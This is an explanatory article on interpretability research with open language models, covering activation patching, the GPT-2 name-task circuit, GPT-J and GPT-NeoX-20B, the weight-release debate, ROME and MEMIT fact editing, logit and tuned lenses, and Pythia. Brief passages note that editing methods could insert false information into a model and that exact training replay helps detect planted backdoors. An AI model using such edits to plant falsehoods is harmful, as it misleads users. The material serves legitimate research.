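# Open Model Checkpoints and Software Tools for Interpretability Research Across Model Sizes

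## What interpretability research needs from a language model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next word well. No programmer writes the rules the model uses to make these predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules from the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

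Interpretability research needs access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the best-known commercial models keep on their own servers. Researchers outside those companies have therefore relied on models whose weights anyone can download. Some developers have also released the training data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Researchers have relied just as much on software that lets them read and change the numbers inside a running model.

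### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models share a design called the transformer. Researchers have studied how its parts work using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Completing such prompts is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated many of them and worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name. GPT-2 small is a 12-layer transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

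The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and of tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors, one per token, are the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that every later step reads from and adds to.

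Each transformer layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. If $x_i$ is the stream entering attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th attention head in that layer, the stream afterwards is $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. Because their outputs are added together, a researcher can study the heads one at a time.

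Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues break a head's work into three steps. The head multiplies the stream at each token $j$ by a matrix to get a "value" vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each token $i$, it takes a weighted average of those values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It then multiplies that average by another matrix and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at token $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$, known as the attention pattern, determine which tokens the head copies from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. In the example prompt, a few late-layer heads at the final token, "to", put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average over the whole set of prompts) and copy that name forward.

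The MLP is a small, ordinary neural network that processes each token's vector separately, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. MLPs have been harder to understand than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and said they had made much less progress on them. Wang and colleagues did not analyze the internals of MLPs either, although GPT-2 small fails at the name task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

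After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes it a convenient measure of preference. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 99.3% of prompts and gave it a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reran the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two figures need not conflict, since the 99.3% counts a prompt as a success whenever "Mary" gets a higher logit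 than "John", even if a third word gets a higher logit than both.

### Probes, ablation, patching and circuits

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing a prompt, such as one head's output or the residual stream at the token "to" after the seventh layer. Activations change with the prompt, while parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Researchers can read activations or change them. One way to read them is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone. For the name task, a researcher could record the stream at the second "John" over thousands of prompts and train a probe to predict whether that name has occurred before. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to intervene in the computation.

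Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do without it. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the output having its usual average value. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which person is which.

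Activation patching is more precise. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and watches the output. As *PatchLens* (2026) lays out the procedure, it takes two prompts and three forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model over a text):

1. Run the original prompt, whose answer is "Mary", and save its activations.
2. Run a prompt that differs in one word, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John".
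3. Run the second prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved one.

If the output shifts from "John" towards "Mary", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two cases. Repeating the third pass for every layer and token maps where that information is located.

Activation patching results are easy to over-interpret. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. It does not detect components that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Patching from the original run into the altered one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C needs input from both A and B. Restoring either one alone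 has no effect because the other is still wrong, so a researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both. If C needs only one of the two inputs, breaking either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who only breaks components one at a time will miss both.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the other name. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was ablated.

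That 87% somewhat overstates how complete the explanation is. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing something else took over the copying. The researchers included these backup heads in the circuit, but a deliberate search still found groups of heads whose removal changed the logit difference by very different amounts in the circuit and the full model. The gap was as large as 3.09, when the original logit difference was 3.56. The explanation is therefore incomplete even for the best-studied task in a small model, with full access to the weights.

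### Levels of access

How much of this a researcher can do depends on what the developer releases. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish black-box access to outputs alone, white-box access to weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and documentation. For interpretability it helps to divide outside-the-box access further, because researchers use data and checkpoints to answer different questions.

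**Text output only.** A chat product gives only text, and an application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to a model, gives roughly the same. A researcher can use this output to study behaviour, for example by sending the name prompt a thousand times and counting the answers, or by altering the wording. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small. When they inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Knowing the circuit gave them the idea, but they concede that someone could have found such sentences without it. A researcher cannot tell from output alone which components failed, and cannot even calculate the logit difference if the interface returns only text.

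Closed models also cause problems for behavioural studies. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out that providers change their models and retire old versions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March 2023 version and a June 2023 version, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% from one version to the next. A product may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given answer. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are not sufficient for mechanistic interpretability. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any computation they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. If developers offered it, this access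 would permit everything described in the previous section.

**Weights.** Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, read and patch its activations, and train it further. Others can check the results by downloading the same weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as current examples. However, the final weights don't show how the model developed during training. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small has backup heads because OpenAI trained it with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. The guess is reasonable, but testing it would require another model trained the same way without dropout, or at least a view of the heads as they formed. Researchers also can't trace a behaviour to its source in the training data from the weights alone. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*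 (2026) cites OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, whose documentation says little about the training data except that it contains trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Michaelov and colleagues accordingly rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic work.

**Weights and training data.** With the training data, a researcher can search for a sentence the model has produced and see whether the model could have memorised it. They can also count how often a fact appears in the data and compare that with how reliably the model recalls it. Many people reserve the term "open source" for releases that include the data and training code. By that standard Meta's Llama models fall short, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, because Meta publishes the code for running them but not for training them. Even with the data, a researcher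 sees only the finished model, so they cannot tell whether a mechanism developed gradually or appeared all at once, or which of two mechanisms came first.

If a model's weights, training data, and checkpoints are all available, and the order of the data is known, a researcher can load the model from partway through training and know exactly which text it had processed by then. They can check when the name-copying heads appear and whether the model's score on the task rises at the same moment. They can also experiment on the training itself. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) took checkpoints from near the end of training, changed the pronouns in the remaining data, resumed training, and measured what happened to gender bias. Patching a finished model cannot replace this kind of experiment.

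Even this level does not normally let anyone reproduce a run exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers changes the last digits of the total, and different chips use different orders. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly therefore ends up with slightly different weights. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every such operation for OPEN-1B so that an outsider can replay any training step bit for bit. Exact replay matters most to someone who suspects undisclosed data or a planted backdoor. The published checkpoints are usually enough for studying mechanisms, because the researcher wants to examine that particular model and does not need to rebuild it.

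### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Around 2020, the public had the weights of OpenAI's smaller language models but could use its large one, GPT-3, only through an API. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, such as generating fake news. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the 124-million-parameter version came out in February, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. The 1.5-billion version followed in November. Because the weights of all four sizes were public, GPT-2 was a natural subject for interpretability research. But OpenAI published only the final state of each model, and it did not publish WebText, the dataset it trained them on.

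GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) offered it that June through a "text in, text out" API, at first to a limited group of approved users. It said it kept the weights because selling access would fund its research, few outsiders could afford to run models that large, and it could cut off abusers of an API but could not recall a published model. This severely limited interpretability research on GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI could patch its activations. OpenAI has since retired the original models, so nobody can repeat even the behavioural studies of them.

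Interpretability researchers started with small models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2 and then took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly influenced the output did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than the one they had found in the smaller model. It was therefore unclear from the beginning whether findings from small models hold in large ones, and researchers could use GPT-2 to test this only up to 1.5 billion parameters. Those who could not train a larger model themselves had to wait for someone to publish the weights of one, as the volunteer group EleutherAI did with GPT-J in 2021.

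## Open weights at 6 and 20 billion parameters, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It published the Pile, a large text dataset for training language models, at the end of that year, followed by GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. The main GPT-Neo models had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, roughly the same range as the largest GPT-2. GPT-J has 6 billion and GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion, so researchers could check whether findings from GPT-2 held in models about four and thirteen times the size of its largest version.

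### Training and architecture

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained GPT-J on the Pile with Wang's own software, Mesh Transformer JAX. According to EleutherAI's documentation page, *GPT-J 6B*, the run covered 402 billion tokens on a pod of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs), which Google lent through a research programme. InfoQ (2021) reported that training took about five weeks. The release consisted of the code, the weights, a notebook and a demo website. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows modification and commercial use.

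On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7%. The largest GPT-2 scored 51.2%, and Curie, an OpenAI model that outsiders estimated at 6.7 billion parameters, scored 69.3%. EleutherAI warns that the Pile may contain some test questions, so the scores may slightly overstate GPT-J's ability. Still, researchers could now read and change the activations of a model close to a mid-sized GPT-3.

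*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger training run, which took 1,830 hours on 96 Nvidia A100 processors provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. The model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, roughly 470 billion in all, and started a second pass through the Pile before it finished. The Pile holds over 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, GitHub code and the Enron company's emails. The team released the final weights and checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, hoping that others would use the checkpoints to study how models change during training. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.0% on LAMBADA, compared with 75.2% for the largest GPT-3.

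GPT-J has 28 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 16 attention heads per layer. GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers, a stream of 6,144 numbers and 64 heads. Their shared design differs from GPT-2's in ways that matter for tracing information through the model.

One departure is how the model represents word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B use rotary position embeddings, which act only inside the attention heads. A head decides how much token $m$ should attend to token $n$ by comparing a "query" vector $q_m$ with a "key" vector $k_n$. With rotary embeddings the comparison becomes

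$$q_m^\top R_{n-m}\, k_n$$

where $R_{n-m}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Both models rotate just a quarter of each head's dimensions (64 of 256 in GPT-J). The stream that enters the first layer therefore contains no position vector for a researcher to find.

The other departure is that attention and the MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2 the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. In GPT-NeoX-20B both read the same input:

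$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Running attention and the MLP in parallel reduces communication between chips, and it gave Wang a 15% speed-up. It also changes which circuits are possible, since a head in layer 10 can influence MLPs only from layer 11 onwards. GPT-J uses a single normalisation for both parts. Black and colleagues meant to do the same in GPT-NeoX-20B but applied two by mistake, and they reported that they noticed too late to restart.

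GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B share a design, but besides size they differ in training code, the number of tokens they trained on and how they split text into tokens. The team that built Pythia later criticised earlier model families on these grounds.

Two larger releases followed in 2022, when Meta published OPT and BigScience published BLOOM. The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, an international collaboration, and EleutherAI members contributed to it. OPT and BLOOM each came in a range of sizes, and the table gives the shape of the largest model in each family.

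| Model | Trained by | Layers / width / heads | Training data | Terms of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | Wang and Komatsuzaki, EleutherAI, 2021 | 28 / 4,096 / 16 | The Pile | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, 2022 | 44 / 6,144 / 64 | The Pile | Permissive licence, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps |
| OPT (125M to 175B) | Meta, 2022 | 96 / 12,288 / 96 | Mixed web text, including parts of the Pile and Reddit | Non-commercial research; 175B version on request |
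| BLOOM (560M to 176B) | BigScience, 2022 | 70 / 14,336 / 112 | ROOTS, covering 46 human and 13 programming languages | Open download under a licence that bans listed harmful uses; some intermediate checkpoints, not all sound |

### The argument over releasing weights

The dispute over publishing weights predates EleutherAI. OpenAI justified its staged release of GPT-2 by citing the danger of abuse "at scale". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai site, argues for release and objects that OpenAI never specified what scale it meant. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* sides with OpenAI. It disputes the assumption that access to AI is always good and doubts that the familiar comparison with Photoshop settles the question.

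EleutherAI argues in *Why release a large language model* that some safety research, especially interpretability, requires access to the underlying model, and that some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. The group judged models the size of GPT-3 safe enough to study because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. It wanted researchers to do this work before more dangerous models arrived. Stella Biderman later told the US Senate that EleutherAI's founders thought withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

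EleutherAI responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that withholding weights doesn't stop those most likely to do serious harm. Once OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper, anyone with enough money knew that scaling up would work, and several companies had already built similar models. The group estimates that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper was published. Leahy told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing synthetic text was coming whether or not EleutherAI released a model, and that the most it could do was let academics and others with few resources study the technology. Black and colleagues add that companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model.

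This answer is stronger for some actors than for others. A government that wants a propaganda model can train one, so withholding GPT-J does little to stop it. A small-time fraudster can't train a 6-billion-parameter model but can download one, so OpenAI's point that only an API lets a provider cut off abusers applies here. EleutherAI responds that harm is heavy-tailed, with the worst 1% of actors causing more than 99% of it, so small-time fraudsters add little to the total. If that is right, the argument mostly holds, but EleutherAI gives no data for either of its 99% figures.

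The group also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of this release, in particular that the leading companies already had stronger models and would gain little from it. The AI policy writer Jack Clark (2021) did not accept every argument but was glad EleutherAI had made them in public, as he wrote in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*. He contrasted this with Google, which had supplied computing power without explaining why.

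The research argument for releasing the weights is easier to check, because researchers soon used both models for work they could not have done through an API.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

The best-known example is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied where a model stores facts. It began with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a method it called causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle", but it usually fails to when the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". They then restore one activation from the clean run and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

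If $h$ is the restored activation, $o$ the correct answer, and $\mathbb{P}_*$ the probability in the noisy run, then the indirect effect of $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

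They tested the idea by changing a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a lookup table. An input vector $k$ stands for the subject, and $Wk$ is the information that the layer returns about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher needs a new matrix that returns a chosen vector $v_*$ for the Space Needle's key $k_*$ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. The solution is

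$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The matrix $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, describes the layer's usual inputs and keeps the change away from directions heavily used for other facts. The researchers computed $k_*$ by averaging the layer's internal activation at the subject's last token over 50 random lead-in texts. They found $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for one that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".

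The edit formula did not have to change for GPT-J, since GPT-J's MLPs have the same kind of output matrix, but every measurement behind it did. A researcher who carries the method to a new model has to:

1. Collect facts that the new model already completes correctly.
2. Set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the new model's embeddings.
3. Repeat the tracing and choose a layer. For GPT-J, ROME's default is layer 6 of 28. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best around layer 18 of 48.
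4. Run sample text through the new model to estimate $C$ at that layer.
5. Compute $k_*$ and $v_*$ for each fact and apply the formula.

To score the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with paraphrases, to test whether the edit holds when the wording changes, and with questions about similar subjects, to test whether the edit wrongly changes those answers too. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model prefers the new answer, how often it does so on paraphrases, and how often it still prefers the true answer for similar subjects. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-J also made the model prefer the new answer every time, but the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 10.3% of the time, so the method scored 25.5.

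One test edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL described him as an inventor of vaccines, and the physicist Robert Millikan's field stayed the same. Two rival methods made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers rated ROME's output as more consistent with the new fact than that of a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change what the model gives as Seattle's landmark.

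### Ten thousand edits with MEMIT

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts and to GPT-NeoX-20B. They repeated the tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts that the model completed correctly, and found that the MLPs in layers 3 through 8 mattered. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each edit across all of these layers.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the stream should hold at the last layer of the range, by gradient descent as before. It then works upwards from the lowest layer, asking each MLP to supply an equal share of the remaining difference. Changing one layer alters what later layers receive, so it recomputes the activations after each step. Within a layer the update is

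$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, and $R$ is the gap between what the layer should return for them and what it returns now. $C_0$ represents everything the layer already stores, as $C$ does in ROME, and the researcher chooses its weight. ROME forces its one new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new facts, so it still works with thousands of new facts.

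| Method and model | Facts edited | New answer preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | Neighbours correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 at a time | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX-20B | 10,000 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 82.0 |

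Before any edit, GPT-J got 83.5% of the neighbour questions right and GPT-NeoX-20B got 81.6%, so MEMIT lowered each model's score by about ten points. ROME worked well on GPT-J up to about ten facts and began to degrade at 32. At 10,000 its scores were near 50%, which is chance level because each test compares the probabilities the model gives to two answers. Making 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME.

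GPT-J fitted on one 48 GB graphics card, while GPT-NeoX-20B needed at least two, so a university lab could run the experiment. The researchers acknowledged that this also matters for misuse, since someone with the weights could use the same method to insert false or damaging information into a model.

### What later work found about tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that causal tracing finds where facts are stored. When they averaged over many facts at each layer, editing success and tracing effects both peaked in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for each fact separately on GPT-J. If tracing locates a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing score is high.

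"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet the methods could still change them.

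ROME's high scores limit what those percentages can show. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict, and much of what layer choice explains probably comes from that last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, success measures and models, so the high scores can't fully explain it. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with a noisy subject and the goal of restoring the true answer. Tracing then predicted success a little, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

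A plausible explanation is that every layer adds to the same running total, so a strong enough vector written at layer 5 can outweigh what layer 17 adds later. ROME shows where a researcher can overwrite a fact, but the model may store the fact elsewhere. The result weakens the case for using causal tracing to guide edits more than it undermines tracing itself, which still measures which activations are sufficient to restore an answer.

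Researchers have continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests ROME, MEMIT and two later editing methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, on a toy transformer with two layers. Tracing gave the first MLP a higher score than the second, so the edits were made to the first. This matches the GPT-2 pattern, but a choice between only two layers is weak evidence that tracing identifies the right place to edit.

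The other problem is that successive edits damage the model. MEMIT's 10,000 facts went in as a single batch, but keeping a model up to date would mean making edits over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another, using a random subset of 2,000 CounterFact examples for MEMIT. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as edits accumulated, and then the model suddenly collapsed. ROME installed every fact until the collapse, but a single bad edit could trigger it. MEMIT missed some facts but lasted considerably longer. MEMIT is therefore better for most purposes, though neither method is a dependable way to maintain a model's knowledge.

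### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Editing methods carried over to the EleutherAI models with new measurements and little else. The logit lens needed a repair. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to see what GPT-2 "would predict" if it stopped early. The lens takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

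Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation. On GPT-2 the readings look sensible. Early layers give vague predictions, which get closer to the model's final prediction in later layers.

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the same method often fails on GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the lens's top guess in many layers was simply the word the model had just read. To see why, write the final stream as the current one plus everything that later layers will add:

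$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{i>\ell} (\text{output of layer } i)$$

The logit lens drops the sum of later layers' contributions, which does no harm if those contributions average to zero and all layers represent words along the same directions. Neither condition has to hold, because training only adjusts the unembedding to decode the last layer's output. For instance, later layers may add a large constant vector to every token, and leaving it out skews every prediction in the same way. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over a large sample of text and comparing them with the model's own average predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B the two differed by roughly 4 to 5 bits in most layers, a very large gap for averages that should agree.

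The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ adds the missing average contribution, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's directions into those the unembedding uses. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is called an affine map. To train it, the researchers freeze the model and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In GPT-NeoX-20B each $A_\ell$ contains about 38 million numbers, which have to be learned rather than read from the model's weights.

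Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models up to GPT-NeoX-20B. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and its average predictions were much closer to the model's own. When they removed directions from the residual stream, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, which is some evidence that the lens reads information the model uses. They also showed that changes in the predictions from layer to layer could reveal prompt injection attacks.

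Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, it may do some of the later layers' computation itself and so hide an intermediate step. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) avoided it for this reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models pass through English when they process other languages. The plain logit lens showed English words in the middle layers before the answer appeared in the target language, whereas the tuned lens would have been trained to map those English states straight to the non-English answer. The cruder logit lens can therefore be the better choice for studying intermediate steps, provided it works on the model at all.

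## Pythia and the design of a matched-size suite

The logit lens results cannot show whether size makes the lens fail, because GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM differ from GPT-2 in training data, architecture and training code as well as in size. Isolating the effect of size requires a set of models that differ in size and as little else as possible. EleutherAI trained such a set, called Pythia, and released the current version in spring 2023.

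Researchers outside interpretability had already noticed this gap. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who studied in 2022 how memorisation changes with model size, repeatedly remarked that they lacked a suitable suite. According to *Pythia*, they settled for the GPT-Neo family, although its models were trained on slightly different data in different orders.

### Three requirements for a research suite

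Biderman and colleagues set three requirements. Public access means that anyone can download the models and their training data. Training provenance means that the developers publish intermediate checkpoints, train every model on the data in the same order, document the settings, and let researchers link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had processed by then. Consistency across scale means that models of every size share one set of design decisions, that these decisions stay reasonably close to how people train leading models, and that the sizes span several orders of magnitude.

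They then graded the existing families. In the table, "GPT-Neo" includes GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. T5 is a Google model family. Ada and DaVinci are OpenAI's names for its smallest and largest GPT-3 models, which outsiders estimate have about 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

| Family | Models and sizes | Public models | Public data | Known training order | Same order at every size | Checkpoints |
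|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, from 124M to 1.5B | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 4, from Ada to DaVinci | partly | no | no | no | 1 |
| GPT-Neo | 6, from 125M to 20B | yes | yes | yes | no | 30 |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| T5 | 5, from 60M to 11B | yes | yes | no | no | 1 |
| BLOOM | 5, from 560M to 176B | yes | partly | partly | partly | 8 |
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 154 |

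BLOOM gets half marks because researchers had to apply for access to its data, and because whenever training diverged, BigScience rewound the run and skipped the text that caused the problem without documenting what it skipped. The checkpoint column gives the lowest number of checkpoints for any model in each family, so GPT-Neo is listed with 30 even though EleutherAI published about 150 for GPT-NeoX-20B.

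OPT shows why a suite has to meet all the requirements at once. Meta fed every OPT model its data in the same order, but outsiders cannot use that order because the data is not public. The table also shows that Pythia's largest model is about a fifteenth the size of the largest OPT or BLOOM model, so Pythia can't help a researcher who needs a model on the scale of GPT-3.

### The Pile, with and without duplicates

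EleutherAI's model page, *pythia 6.9b*, divides the Pile's 22 sources into five groups: academic writing, internet text, prose such as Project Gutenberg's books, dialogue such as YouTube subtitles, and miscellaneous. The page warns that the Pile contains profanity and offensive text, which the models may reproduce.

Biderman and colleagues chose the Pile because it was free and public, models trained on it had scored better than models trained on two popular web-crawl datasets, and many other developers, including EleutherAI, had already used it. They considered a multilingual dataset but did not feel qualified to vet one, and BigScience had not yet released ROOTS when they started. The models therefore work only in English, so Pythia can't be used for questions like Wendler and colleagues' about whether Llama 2 uses English as an intermediate step when producing other languages.

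Large text collections contain many near-copies of the same document, and earlier research had found that models memorise less when trained without them. EleutherAI therefore trained a second set of eight models on a deduplicated Pile. It found near-copies using MinHash with a threshold of 0.87. MinHash reduces each document to a short signature and estimates how much two documents overlap from the share of matching entries in their signatures. Deduplication cut the Pile from about 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

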